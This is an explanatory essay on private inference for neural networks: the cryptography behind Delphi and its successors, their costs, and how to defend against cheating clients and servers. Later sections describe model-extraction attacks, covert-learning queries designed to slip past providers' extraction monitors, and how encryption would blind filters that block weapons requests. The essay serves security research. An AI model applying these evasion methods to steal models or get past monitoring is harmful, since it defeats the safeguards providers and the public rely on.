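Homomorphic encryption lets a server do arithmetic on numbers it cannot read. Suppose the client encrypts 7 and sends the result to the server. Without the key, the server can turn it into an encryption of 3·7 + 4, which the client decrypts to get 25. A linear layer only requires adding to encrypted numbers and multiplying them by numbers the server knows, and both operations take fairly little compute. Multiplying two encrypted numbers together takes more. The encryption also hides each number under random noise, which grows with every operation and eventually makes the result unreadable. Packing many numbers into one encrypted message saves some compute. In Gazelle, one message holds 2,048 numbers, and a single operation acts on all of them.

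The client can decrypt the result, so the server must also keep the result from revealing the weights. Juvekar and colleagues require function privacy, which means that someone with the key learns the answer from the encrypted result but nothing else about how the server calculated it.

Secret sharing splits a number into random-looking parts that reveal it only when combined. Delphi does this with modular arithmetic. Modulo 101, for example, the numbers run from 0 to 100 and then start again, so −2 is the same as 99. To share the number 17, a computer can pick 11 at random as one part, which makes the other part 6. Someone who sees only the 11 learns nothing about the original number, because the other part could be any number from 0 to 100, and so could the total.

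A garbled circuit is an encrypted form of a computation that one party prepares and the other carries out without reading the numbers inside it. The parties first express the computation as logic gates that act on single bits, such as an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. In Delphi, the server prepares the circuit. For every wire, it picks two long random strings called labels, one for 0 and one for 1. For every gate, it makes a table with a row for each combination of inputs. Each row contains the label for the correct output, encrypted with the two matching input labels, and the server shuffles the rows so that their order reveals nothing.

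A client with one label for each input wire can decrypt exactly one row of a gate's table, which gives it one label for the output wire. It continues gate by gate without learning whether any label means 0 or 1. The client gets the labels for its own input bits through oblivious transfer, a protocol in which the server offers two strings and the client receives the one it chooses, without the server learning which. Asking the server for the labels directly would reveal the bits. Each garbled circuit can be used only once, because a client that obtained both labels for a wire could decrypt extra rows and compare the results.

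### One linear step, modulo 101

Suppose a layer has one weight, w = 3, and one bias, b = 2, both belonging to the server. The client's input is x = 5, so the layer should produce 3·5 + 2 = 17.

Delphi starts before the client has an input. In this preparation phase:

1. The client picks a random mask, r = 7, encrypts it and sends it to the server.
2. The server picks its own random mask, s = 10. Working on the encrypted number, it calculates 3·7 − 10 and sends the result back, still encrypted.
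3. The client decrypts the result, 11, and keeps it.

The online phase begins when the client has its input:

4. The client sends x − r, which is 5 − 7 = −2, without encrypting it.
5. The server calculates 3·(−2) + 2 + 10 = 6 and keeps the result.

The client now holds 11 and the server holds 6. These are secret shares of 17, the correct answer, which neither party has seen.

| | Client | Server |
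|---|---|---|
| Knows at the start | x = 5, r = 7 | w = 3, b = 2, s = 10 |
| Receives in preparation | 11, encrypted with its own key | 7, encrypted with the client's key |
| Receives online | Nothing | −2 |
| Holds at the end | 11 | 6 |

The −2 does not help the server work out the client's input. An input of 20 with a mask of 22 would also have given −2, and every other possible input has exactly one mask that fits. The client chose its mask at random, so all of these are equally likely. The 11 does not help the client work out the server's weight either, because a weight of 4 and a server mask of 17 would have produced the same number. The masks would protect these values even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, but the encrypted 7 is safe only as long as nobody can break the encryption.

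A real layer works the same way, except that the weight becomes a grid W, and x, r, b and s become lists of numbers. The client ends up with Wr − s and the server with W(x − r) + b + s. Adding the two shares cancels the masks and leaves Wx + b. Real weights are fractions, so the parties first scale them up to whole numbers, and they use a much larger modulus than 101. Gazelle's modulus has about 20 bits, or roughly a million possible values.

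The parties need new masks for every query. If the client reused r = 7 for an input of 8, it would send 1, and the server could subtract the earlier −2 to learn that the two inputs differ by 3. The server would reveal even more by reusing its mask. If it kept s = 10 while the client changed its mask to 8, the client would decrypt 3·8 − 10 = 14, subtract the earlier 11 and get the weight, 3. This is why *Tabula* (2022) calls Delphi's preparation a "per-input" phase. A provider can run this phase overnight, but has to repeat it for each query it expects.

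### The ReLU step

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Modulo 101, the numbers from 51 to 100 stand for negatives, so 99, which stands for −2, should become 0. Neither party can tell from its own share whether the total is negative. For example, if the client holds 60 and the server holds 58, the total is 118, which is 17 modulo 101 and therefore positive. If the server holds 20 instead, the total is 80, which stands for −21.

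The parties use a garbled circuit to combine the shares without revealing the total. The client also picks a mask for the next layer, say 40. It chose this mask and received its share of 11 during preparation, so the server can send it the garbled circuit and the labels for both numbers in advance. During the online phase the server only has to send the labels for its own share, 6. The client then works through the circuit, which does the following:

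1. It adds the shares, 11 + 6 = 17, and subtracts 101 if the total is 101 or more.
2. It compares the result with 50. Since 17 is smaller, it stands for a positive number and ReLU leaves it alone.
3. It subtracts the client's new mask, 17 − 40 = −23, which is 78 modulo 101.

The client gets this result in a form that only the server can read, and sends it to the server. If the client could read the 78, it could add its mask of 40 and recover the 17. The server can read the 78 but learns nothing from it, because it doesn't know the mask.

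As in the first layer, the server now has a masked input to multiply by the second layer's weights. The parties prepared for this multiplication earlier, using the mask of 40. They alternate between linear steps and garbled circuits until the last layer, when the server sends its final share to the client. The client adds its own share to get the answer.

### From CryptoNets to Delphi

Four years before Delphi, Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues (2016), in *CryptoNets*, ran an entire neural network on homomorphically encrypted data. The client sends its encrypted input, the server does all the calculations on the encrypted numbers, and the client decrypts the answer. ReLU is very difficult to calculate on encrypted data, so the researchers replaced it with squaring, which takes only one multiplication, and retrained the network. The retrained network still classified handwritten digits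 with 99 per cent accuracy.

Juvekar and colleagues report that a run of CryptoNets took 297.5 seconds and 372 megabytes of communication. But Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues could make about 59,000 predictions an hour on one PC, so each run must have handled several thousand images together. A single prediction would still have taken about five minutes, so the system might have suited a hospital checking a day's scans overnight better than a doctor with one patient.

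Gazelle processed a single image with the same kind of network in 0.03 seconds, exchanging half a megabyte of data. It uses homomorphic encryption only within each linear layer. After each one, the server adds a random mask to the encrypted result and the client decrypts it, so each party holds a share of the result. Once they have applied the non-linear function, the client encrypts its new share. This fresh encryption keeps noise from building up across layers, so the parties can use a simpler and faster form of encryption. However, the client has to stay online and take part in every layer.

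The comparison slightly favours Gazelle, because the network used squares its numbers and so needs no garbled circuits. On another digit-reading network, with ReLU and a step that picks the largest of several numbers, Gazelle took 0.81 seconds and 70 megabytes. On a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of things like cars and birds, it took 12.9 seconds and 1,236 megabytes, compared with 544 seconds and 9,272 megabytes for MiniONN, an earlier system.

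Juvekar and colleagues ran both parties on machines in the same Amazon data centre. A clinic with a 100-megabit-per-second connection would need about 99 seconds just to transfer Gazelle's 1,236 megabytes.

Delphi moved the homomorphic encryption into the preparation phase, so the server multiplies ordinary numbers after the input arrives. It also includes a planner, a program that searches for a version of the network that balances speed and accuracy well. Mishra and colleagues reported that together, the two changes cut prediction time by a factor of 22 compared with the best earlier system. For ResNet-32, an image network with 32 layers, Delphi needed about 3.8 seconds and 60 megabytes in the online phase, against about 82 seconds and 560 megabytes for Gazelle.

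| System | Task | Time | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoNets (2016) | Handwritten digits | 297.5 seconds a run | 372 MB |
| Gazelle (2018) | Handwritten digits, same network design | 0.03 seconds | 0.5 MB |
| Gazelle (2018) | CIFAR-10 photographs | 12.9 seconds | 1,236 MB |
| Delphi (2020) | Photographs, ResNet-32 | 3.8 seconds, online only | 60 MB, online only |

Delphi's figures in the table leave out the preparation, which is a large omission. Even in Gazelle, which prepares less, preparation took 940 of the 1,236 megabytes for CIFAR-10. At that rate, a clinic that sent a thousand pictures a day would have to receive 940 gigabytes of garbled circuits before its first query. Preparing in advance shortens the doctor's wait but doesn't remove the cost of the computers and the network.

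### Why ReLU costs more than multiplication

When a network runs without encryption, ReLU takes very little computation. *SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports that linear layers account for nearly 95 per cent of the work in a modern network. Under a cryptographic protocol, ReLU takes more work than the linear layers.

In Juvekar and colleagues' timings, one ReLU took about 1,600 times as long as one multiplication, counting only online time. Multiplying a list of 1,024 encrypted numbers by a 128 × 1,024 grid of weights, which involves 131,072 multiplications, took about 16 milliseconds. Applying ReLU to 1,000 numbers took 201 milliseconds online and another 89 in preparation.

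The parties also exchanged 7.1 megabytes for those 1,000 ReLUs, or about 7 kilobytes each. The input to each ReLU fits in 20 bits, which is less than three bytes. Garbling accounts for the rest, because every gate in the circuit needs its own encrypted table, every wire needs its own labels, and the parties can't reuse any of them.

The linear layers need little computation because multiplication and addition work directly on masked numbers. The server can multiply the masked input, −2, by its weight without knowing the real input, since the mask cancels later. But the parties can't check whether a number is negative this way, because the answer depends on the full value, which neither may see. They have to break the number into bits and compare them inside the circuit instead. *Circa* (2021), which tries to speed up this step, identifies the evaluation of garbled circuits as the largest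 source of overhead in Delphi's online phase.

Delphi's planner replaces some of the ReLUs with a quadratic function, which involves squaring. In Gazelle, squaring 2,048 numbers took 1.4 milliseconds and less than a tenth of a megabyte. But squaring turns −4 into 16, while ReLU turns it into 0, and squaring over several layers makes large numbers enormous. A network with too many squares is therefore hard to train and may lose accuracy, so the planner keeps ReLU where the network needs it most.

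Other researchers kept ReLU and replaced the garbled circuit. Checking whether a shared number is negative amounts to comparing two private numbers. Cryptographers call this the millionaires' problem, after two millionaires who want to find out who is richer without revealing their wealth. According to *Fusion*, by Dong, Weng and colleagues, CrypTFlow2 used a more efficient solution to this problem for ReLU, and its successor Cheetah improved on it.

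### Transformers

Transformers are harder to run privately than image networks because they use operations that take more work than the sign check in ReLU. Every attention layer uses softmax, which requires exponentials and a division. Transformers also often replace ReLU with GELU, a smooth curve with a similar shape. They repeatedly rescale their numbers through layer normalisation, which requires a square root.

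Attention causes another difficulty because it multiplies numbers that both come from the client's text. Delphi's masks work for a linear layer because the server knows the weights. In attention, neither party may know either of the numbers to be multiplied. The usual solution with secret shares is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c. The parties hold shares of all three but know none of them. To multiply x by y, they reveal x − a and y − b to each other, and then calculate

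xy = c + (x − a)·b + (y − b)·a + (x − a)(y − b)

Suppose that x is 4, y is 6, a is 10 and b is 20, so c is 200. The parties reveal −6 and −14, but nobody can learn anything about 4 and 6 from these without the random numbers. The formula gives 200 − 120 − 140 + 84 = 24. Each party can do this with its own shares of a, b and c, and one of them adds the 84. Every multiplication uses up a triple and needs another exchange of messages.

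In *EncFormer*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a two-party protocol that, by their figures, runs BERT, a transformer Google released in 2018, faster than three earlier protocols. They did not compare it with Nimbus, a two-party protocol from 2024. EncFormer handles the large multiplications, including those in attention, with homomorphic encryption on a graphics processor. It then converts the results into secret shares for softmax, GELU and layer normalisation. Converting between the two forms adds major overhead of its own. The encryption works on complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Earlier protocols left the imaginary part empty, but EncFormer puts a second number there, which halves the conversion overhead.

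The smaller version of BERT has about 110 million parameters. The table shows what it takes to process one text of 128 tokens, or roughly 96 words.

| Protocol | Fast local network | Slow long-distance link | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOLT | 15.5 minutes | 122.7 minutes | 63.6 GB |
| BumbleBee | 4.3 minutes | 21.3 minutes | 5.8 GB |
| BLB | 2.5 minutes | 13.2 minutes | 3.0 GB |
| EncFormer | 2.1 minutes | 8.9 minutes | 2.2 GB |

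The communication figures exclude the traffic for converting between encrypted values and secret shares, which adds about a tenth to EncFormer's total. Without protection, the same processor runs the model in 4.5 milliseconds, so the protection makes inference nearly 30,000 times slower.

EncFormer's lead over BLB is less certain than the table suggests. Zhu and colleagues took the other protocols' figures from the original papers, where each team had used its own machines. They also measured EncFormer's computing time and added a calculated delay for each type of connection, rather than timing it over real networks. Das and colleagues found similar problems throughout the field. Of the 1,891 possible pairs among their 62 systems, only one had directly comparable published results, because one team had rebuilt the other's system. They found real cryptographic progress in 49 of the papers,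 but always mixed with other changes, such as a simpler model or faster hardware. Better hardware may explain a 20 per cent lead, but it can't explain the drop from BOLT's 63.6 gigabytes to EncFormer's 2.2, because hardware does not change how much data a protocol sends.

Part of EncFormer's speed comes from changing the model. Zhu and colleagues replaced softmax, GELU and layer normalisation with simpler approximations and retrained BERT to work with them. BERT's accuracy fell from 92.4 to 91.8 per cent on a test of whether film reviews are positive, and from 72.6 to 70.0 per cent on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The second test has only 277 questions, so the drop is seven answers. The simplified model scored about the same without encryption, so the approximations caused most of the loss.

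BERT processes a text in one pass, but a model that generates text must run once for every token. Das and colleagues report that BumbleBee, the largest two-party demonstration in their cost estimates, takes 832 seconds and exchanges 5.6 gigabytes of data per token for a model in the 7-billion-parameter class. At that rate, a clinic that wants a 150-word summary, about 200 tokens, would wait 46 hours and exchange more than a terabyte. BumbleBee ran on ordinary processors, so graphics processors would probably reduce the wait, but not the amount of data. For a model with 70 billion parameters, Das and colleagues project about 2.3 hours per token.

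A system called SIGMA has run a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, in 38 seconds per token. But it needs a third party, called a dealer, to generate secret keys for the client and the server in advance, and the dealer must not collude with either of them. SIGMA's security guarantee is therefore weaker than Delphi's, which requires no trust in outsiders. The keys for one query also take up 419 gigabytes, and the 38 seconds do not include the time to generate or deliver them.

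Das and colleagues found that in 2026, two years after SIGMA's release, its largest model was still the largest anyone had run privately with conventional protection, while the largest public models had passed a trillion parameters. Some researchers are trying to avoid the constant exchange of messages by returning to CryptoNets' approach of keeping the whole calculation encrypted on the server, as in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026).

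### What Delphi does not promise

Delphi lets the client learn the answer, and Mishra and colleagues exclude from their guarantee anything the client can work out from it. With the one-weight model from the earlier example, an input of 5 gives 17 and an input of 6 gives 20. The client can subtract 17 from 20 to find that the weight is 3, and then work out that the bias is 2. It has recovered the whole model from two honest queries, without learning anything from the protocol's other messages. It could have done the same with the trusted go-between. The 2016 attacks on Amazon and BigML used only answers, so they would have worked just as well through Delphi, as would distillation.

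Delphi does not hide the architecture either, including the type and size of each layer. In most systems the architecture reveals nothing about the training data, but Delphi's planner uses that data to decide which ReLUs to replace, so the pattern of replacements may reveal a little about it. With language models, the parties usually also reveal the length of the text. Das and colleagues point out that researchers treat such leaks inconsistently and that some papers do not mention them.

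Mishra and colleagues assume that both parties follow the protocol. A server that doesn't could return nonsense. Dong and colleagues warn that a server could also follow the protocol but use an inaccurate model that takes less computation to run. For the provider, the greater danger is a dishonest client. According to Xu and colleagues, such a client can recover the weights with far fewer queries than it would need if it used only the model's answers.

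## What private inference leaves open: dishonest parties and unread queries

Delphi keeps a hospital's weights secret only from clinics that follow the protocol. Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues showed in *Muse* in 2021 that a client that departs from this kind of protocol can learn the weights with 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that uses answers alone. Mishra and Lehmkuhl had led the work on Delphi, one of the protocols vulnerable to this attack.

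A hospital that adopted Delphi to reassure its customers could therefore have weaker protection for its weights than with an ordinary interface.

### Why a protocol can leak more than an ordinary interface

With an ordinary interface, the client only sends a query and receives an answer. Under Delphi, the client also holds a share of every intermediate result and sends numbers back to the server at every layer, so a deep network gives a dishonest client many chances to interfere. The server can't easily detect this, because the masks hide the client's numbers whether or not they are correct.

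In the slides for a talk on *MUSE*, Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues explain why interfering between layers helps a client so much. A network is hard to recover from its answers mostly because non-linear steps such as ReLU destroy information about the layer before. Without them the network would be one linear system, about as easy to solve as the logistic regressions on Amazon's service in 2016. A client that can interfere between layers can avoid much of that loss.

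The attack also recovers the weights exactly, whereas the earlier one only approximated them. The number of queries it needs grows with the number of parameters but not with the network's depth. The team tested it on networks a hundred times deeper than the earlier attack handled, with sixty times as many parameters.

None of this contradicts Delphi's security proof, which covers only parties that follow the protocol. Srinivasan and colleagues list CrypTFlow2, Gazelle, SecureML, MiniONN and EzPC alongside Delphi as examples of the vulnerable design, in which the two parties hold secret shares between layers. Judging by its design, CryptoNets should be safe from this attack, because its client does nothing between sending the encrypted input and receiving the encrypted answer.

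The finding's importance depends on who the clients are. Lehmkuhl and colleagues argue that a provider runs one server and has a reputation to lose, while its many clients have varied motives and can easily stay anonymous. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February 2026 suggest that their concern about clients was justified.

### Making the client prove its numbers

Muse repairs Delphi by attaching a tag to the numbers that the client receives during preparation, so that the server can later check whether the client has changed them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Conan*, give a standard formula for such a tag:

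tag = K + Δ·x

Here x is the number to protect, and K and Δ are random numbers that only the checking party knows. In the earlier example, arithmetic is modulo 101 and the client holds a share of 11. If the server's secrets are K = 20 and Δ = 5, the client's tag is 20 + 5·11 = 75. To pass off 12 as its share, the client would need the tag 80. It doesn't know Δ, so it can't tell which of the 101 possible values is the right tag, and a guess has a 1 in 101 chance of being correct. With the 44-bit numbers that Chen and colleagues use, the chance is about 1 in 18 trillion.

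The tags alone don't secure the ReLU step. The client gets its labels for Delphi's garbled circuit through oblivious transfer, which can't check whether the client chose honestly. Lehmkuhl and colleagues replaced oblivious transfer with a protocol that releases the labels for the client's number only if that number is valid. The client then can't run the garbled circuit on other values, because it can't invent working labels for them.

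Muse does most of its checking before the client has a query. Lehmkuhl and colleagues report that its online phase is 1.7 to 2.2 times slower than that of an equivalent protocol without the checks and exchanges 1.4 times as much data. They report more overhead in the preparation, which, on a network for CIFAR-10 photographs, took about 2.2 times as long as Delphi's and exchanged 20 times as much data. Xu and colleagues, who were presenting a faster replacement for Muse, put both its computation and its communication at no less than 15 times Delphi's. The two sets of figures are roughly consistent for data but not for computing time.

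Nearly all of the extra data comes from ReLU. Xu and colleagues give the communication for a single ReLU in Muse as

2dλ + 190κλ + 232κ²

and in its successor SIMC, which Chandran, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *SIMC*, designed for the same purpose, as

2cλ + 4κλ + 6κ²

where κ is the length of each number in bits, λ is the security parameter (typically 128), and d and c count the gates in the circuit. For 44-bit numbers, the terms after the first come to about 190 kilobytes in Muse and 4 kilobytes in SIMC. A seven-layer CIFAR-10 network that researchers often use for these tests has about 173,000 ReLUs, so the saving is roughly 32 gigabytes per photograph. SIMC achieves it by using the garbled circuit's own labels to encrypt the tagged results, where Muse needed a separate multiplication protocol.

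SIMC 2.0, by Xu and colleagues, shrinks the garbled circuit again. ReLU multiplies a number by 1 if it is positive and by 0 if it isn't, so only the sign test has to happen inside the circuit, and a more efficient protocol can do the multiplication. SIMC 2.0 also rearranges the encrypted arithmetic in the linear layers, making them up to 17.4 times faster.

Fang, Zheng and Gu presented *CRISP*, the newest protocol in this line, in February 2026. It replaces garbled circuits with function secret sharing, which splits a function between the two parties much as ordinary secret sharing splits a number.

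| Protocol | Compared with | Time | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse, online phase | An equivalent protocol without checks | 1.7 to 2.2 times slower | 1.4 times as much |
| SIMC | Muse | Up to 11.4 times faster | 23 to 29 times less |
| SIMC 2.0 | SIMC | 2.3 to 4.3 times faster | At least 1.3 times less for non-linear layers |
| CRISP | SIMC | Up to 43 per cent less | Up to 94 per cent less |

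Each row comes from the team that built the protocol, and the tests used different networks and machines, so multiplying the gains together would be a mistake, but the trend of improvement is clear enough. Chandran and colleagues even reported that SIMC beat the best protocol of the day that trusted its clients. CRISP took about 22 seconds and 136 megabytes online for one CIFAR-10 photograph, plus 16 seconds and 78 megabytes of preparation. For small image networks, protection against a cheating client no longer adds prohibitive overhead to private inference, which is already slow.

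The soundness of the protection is harder to judge from outside. Fang and colleagues found that SIMC could leak the inputs and outputs of its ReLU steps if an engineer combined it with a later, reusable kind of garbled circuit. An attacker could then recover a layer's weights with ordinary linear regression, and on one layer of a test network their estimates were very close to the true values. SIMC as published doesn't reuse its circuits, so this is a warning to people who try to speed it up. Fang and colleagues' own method omits one of the two checks in the method they built on, because they consider the attack it prevents unrealistic in machine learning. They may be right, but protocol designers once made the same assumption about cheating clients.

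Most new protocols still trust the client. Fang and colleagues say this of the vast majority of work in the field, and Das and colleagues found the same when they counted transformer protocols. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) class BOLT and BumbleBee, two of the fastest recent protocols for BERT, as semi-honest. Their own system, Mosformer, tolerates malicious parties and runs BERT and GPT-2 about as fast as the semi-honest systems once preparation is over. Lehmkuhl and colleagues aimed their attack at image networks. It probably also threatens transformer protocols that pass secret shares between layers, but this is a guess based on the shared design.

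### A server that cheats

The clinic also has reason to distrust the hospital, because Delphi gives it no way to check whether the hospital ran the model the clinic paid for or a cheaper one. Customers of ordinary hosted models face the same problem, and encryption does not reduce the harm if a cheaper model gives a wrong diagnosis.

Chen and colleagues describe a worse attack. In Delphi, the server prepares the garbled circuits, and the client can't see what they compute. A dishonest server can build a circuit that exposes the client's intermediate values and still returns the correct answer, so the clinic would have no sign of the attack. Protocols that replace garbled circuits with oblivious transfer, including CrypTFlow2 and Cheetah, have a similar weakness.

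Dong and colleagues designed Fusion to catch a server that uses a poor model or returns wrong answers. The clinic collects some public images whose correct diagnoses it already knows, makes several copies of each of its own images, shuffles everything together and runs the lot through an ordinary semi-honest protocol. It then checks two things:

- The model must get enough of the public images right.
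- All the copies of each private image must receive the same answer.

Encryption makes this work, because the server can't tell a test image from a real one. To falsify the result for one patient without detection, it would have to pick out every copy of that patient's image and nothing else. With R private images, B copies of each and T public images, the chance of success is at most

R / C(RB + T, B)

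where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose a clinic has one image, makes two copies and adds three public images. There are ten ways to choose two images from five, so the server succeeds one time in ten. With eight private images, eight copies of each and 100 public images, the chance is below one in a trillion.

That safety margin requires 164 runs of the protocol for eight diagnoses, or about 20 per diagnosis. Larger batches need fewer runs per image, because 512 images need only five copies each and the 100 public images add little to the total. A doctor with a single scan would need 109 runs by the same formula.

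For ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, Dong and colleagues report that Fusion takes 8.7 minutes and exchanges 10.1 gigabytes per image over a long-distance connection, in batches of 512. CrypTFlow2, which has no checks, took 10.2 minutes and exchanged 26.7 gigabytes. The savings come from Cheetah, which exchanges far less data than CrypTFlow2, and not from the checks. Fusion can use Cheetah because it is a wrapper that can go around any semi-honest protocol.

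A hundred public images also give only a rough measure of quality. In Dong and colleagues' tests, the accuracy on 100 images varied by about two percentage points either side of the model's true accuracy, so a slightly worse model would often pass. The method would be awkward to adapt to a chatbot, because a language model that samples its tokens at random can give different answers to the same question even when the server's operator is honest, and most questions people ask have no single correct answer to compare with.

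A more serious objection is that Fusion may test the server's answers well but protect the client's inputs poorly. Chen and colleagues warn that adding accuracy checks to a semi-honest protocol doesn't stop a server from stealing the client's inputs while returning correct answers. Dong and colleagues count privacy against a malicious server among Fusion's guarantees, but they rely on the underlying semi-honest protocol to provide it, so the warning seems to apply to Fusion.

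### Proofs of correct inference

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why. A provider can use one to prove that an answer came from a particular model while keeping the weights secret. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, which reveals nothing about them but prevents it from swapping in other weights later. With each answer, it proves that it ran the committed model on the customer's query.

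A zero-knowledge proof lets the customer verify that the model hasn't quietly changed, a check that hosted services have never offered. But the proof protects only the secrets of the provider, who has to see the customer's query, such as a clinic's scan, to produce it.

Chen and colleagues' system, Conan, combines such proofs with private inference. The server first commits to its weights. The client then chooses a test set, and the server proves that the committed model reaches the promised accuracy on it. Because the commitment comes first, the server can't tune a model to the test. The two parties then run private inference on the committed weights. Conan uses tags like Muse's with the roles reversed, so the client holds the secret key and checks the server.

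The accuracy proof took less than 75 seconds in each test and is needed only once per model. Inference over a long-distance connection took 11 seconds for a handwritten digit and 76 seconds for a CIFAR-10 photograph. That is slow, but Chen and colleagues used a single processor thread, and on a local network they still processed the photograph 67 times faster than Overdrive, a general-purpose protocol that guards against cheating by both sides.

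Conan assumes that the client is honest, and Muse assumes that the server is. Each gets much of its speed from letting one trustworthy party check the other. Chen and colleagues say that the Muse family's methods don't carry over to their setting. A hospital and a clinic that distrust each other would have to use something like Overdrive, which is far slower and doesn't check the model's accuracy.

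Chen and colleagues leave large language models to future work. They argue that Conan could run a transformer in principle, but each exponential, division or square root would take between 3,000 and 11,000 multiplication gates.

### The answers are still for sale

Even if someone solved all of these problems and neither party could cheat undetected, the client could still train another model on the answers, as it could through Delphi. Chen and colleagues say that model extraction is outside the scope of every two-party private inference protocol, whether or not the client is malicious.

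At present, the slowness of private inference provides some protection. At BumbleBee's speed, collecting 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each, as many examples as Muennighoff's student model needed, would take a pair of machines more than five years. This protection is accidental, and every speedup that makes private inference more useful to honest customers will weaken it.

Encrypted queries also blind the classifiers that providers use to find distillation, along with the filters that block requests for help with weapons.

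Chen and colleagues come close to stating this conflict between encryption and monitoring. They describe a "fundamental gap" between research on attacks on machine learning and research on cryptographic protocols, and suggest adapting existing defences to work under encryption. They don't discuss what a provider loses when it can't read queries, so the following estimate is an inference from how current monitoring works.

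A provider using private inference would still know who opened each account, how they paid, where they connected from and how often. It would usually also know the length of each query. Much of the evidence Anthropic cited in February 2026 was of this kind, so large, clumsy campaigns would remain visible. The July campaign against OpenAI, which spread its prompts thinly over thousands of users, would probably have been much harder to find.

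### Limits that don't require reading

The simplest limit is a cap on the number of queries. A provider can enforce it without reading the queries, because its server takes part in every run. A copier can get around the cap by opening more accounts, as copiers already do.

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) describes a subtler limit. The customer's computer has to solve a puzzle before the customer can read an answer. The provider estimates how much information each account has extracted from the model so far, and sets harder puzzles for accounts that have extracted more than expected. An ordinary customer would barely notice the delay, and the answers stay as accurate as before. But the estimate depends on what the customer asked and what the model replied. Under private inference, the provider would have to calculate it inside the encrypted protocol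 or set the difficulty by the number of queries alone, which would reduce the scheme to a query cap with puzzles added.

Defences built into the model are easier to combine with encryption, because they treat every query the same way. Dong and colleagues added one to Fusion that slightly distorts the network's internal calculations and so changes the probabilities the client sees. It reduced the accuracy of a copy trained on those answers by up to 42.7 per cent and that of the original by 1.75 per cent, while adding less than 1 per cent to the running time and communication. However, the defence relies on changing probabilities, and a language model's customers mostly want text. Liang and colleagues also found, in experiments on commercial services, that coarser scores hardly hindered imitation, which is a reason for caution about the 42.7 per cent figure.

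*MISLEADER* (2025) takes a related approach, using an ensemble of distilled models as the defence. Most earlier defences relied on a copier's queries looking different from an honest customer's, but this one doesn't. It might therefore work on queries the server can't read, though running several models under encryption would multiply an already heavy computational load.

A provider could also run its classifier inside the encrypted calculation and release the answer only if the query passes, much as Muse releases circuit labels only for a valid number. The provider would learn only that a query had failed. This is an extrapolation from Muse's design, and it would require running a second private model on every query. A clinic whose query was wrongly blocked would also have nobody to appeal to, because the provider couldn't read the query to see what had happened.

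### How much reading could catch

For some simple models, reading the queries provably wouldn't reveal that someone is copying the model, given a common assumption in cryptography. The discussion above applies only where the queries would reveal copying.

Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, imagine a biologist, Alice, who wants to learn which molecules bind to a protein but works in a public laboratory where everyone can see her experiments and their results. Canetti and Karchmer ask whether she can choose experiments that let her learn the binding rule without revealing anything useful to the onlookers. With a hosted model, Alice is the person trying to copy it, the experiments are her queries, and the onlooker is the provider's monitoring software.

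Their definition has two parts. First, the learner must end up, with high probability, with a model nearly as good as the best of the type she is looking for. Second, a program that has only random examples of inputs and outputs must be able to forge her whole exchange of queries and answers so well that no efficient observer can tell it from the real exchange. Cryptographers use the same style of definition for private inference, but here it protects the learner who is copying the model. The definition is only interesting for models that are hard to learn from random examples, since observers could learn any other model from those examples alone.

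The proof relies on the difficulty of a problem called Learning Parity with Noise. A parity function reports whether the number of 1s among certain bits of a string is odd or even. If the choice of bits is secret, someone who sees enough strings with their correct parities can still find it by solving linear equations. But if a fraction of the parities are wrong at random, the equations contradict one another, and nobody knows a fast way to find the secret. Canetti and Karchmer use this difficulty to disguise each query, so that it looks like a random string to everyone except the learner, who knows how to interpret the reply.

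Canetti and Karchmer prove that covert learning is possible for noisy parity functions and, under a stronger version of the assumption, for decision trees of moderate size. In a second version of the model, the onlooker can also tamper with the answers, and a learner who has some reliable examples will either detect the tampering or still learn the rule. They point out that their algorithms would evade software that monitors queries for signs of extraction, and that nobody had offered rigorous guarantees for such software.

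*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) turned this into a general limit on efficient defences that analyse the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defence is complete if it leaves honest clients alone, and sound if it catches clients who are trying to copy the model. If the stronger noise assumption holds, no such defence that meets a basic form of completeness can also be sound for models that a moderately sized decision tree can compute. The theorem is relevant to hosted models because BigML was selling predictions from decision trees in 2016.

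This result is far from covering language models. The covert queries for decision trees look like strings of random bits, and a provider could reasonably block a customer who sent a chatbot random characters. Karchmer extended the method to inputs that aren't uniformly random, but each part of the input must still be independent of the others, and the function may depend on only a few parts. Words in a sentence depend heavily on one another. The theorem also describes what happens as models grow, and doesn't give the number of queries needed for a model of a particular size. Later work has taken the idea towards quantum computing instead. *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025) studies learners who rely on remote quantum data.

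The positive result in Karchmer's paper may matter more for language models. It shows that monitoring queries can provably protect a model that is hard to learn from random examples, because a copier forced to behave like an honest customer gets nothing better than such examples. Language models don't meet that condition, which is why distillation works. A student model learns well from ordinary questions and answers, so a patient copier has little need to send anything an honest customer wouldn't.

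## Running a language model on encrypted prompts

Delphi and its successors need the client's computer at every layer. A language model can instead run entirely on the server under encryption, an approach CryptoNets used in 2016. Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 20 systems that run language models this way, the largest model having 8 billion parameters. Earlier surveys had concluded that computing non-linear functions was not feasible under this kind of encryption.

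The team also published a reference system called POLARIS, which runs BERT-Tiny and BERT-Mini. These small versions of BERT, with about 4 million and 11 million parameters, are useful for comparing designs but can't write a summary. POLARIS and the 20 surveyed systems all use an encryption scheme called CKKS, named after the initials of its four inventors.

### What the clinic sends

Suppose the clinic wants a model to read a patient's notes under CKKS. The clinic's computer splits the text into tokens and looks up each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. It encrypts the embeddings with a secret key that never leaves the clinic, then sends them to the server with evaluation keys, which let the server multiply and rearrange the encrypted numbers but not decrypt them.

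The server holds the weights unencrypted. It runs every layer on the encrypted lists and returns an encrypted result, which only the clinic can read. The clinic can disconnect during the calculation because the server doesn't need the secret key.

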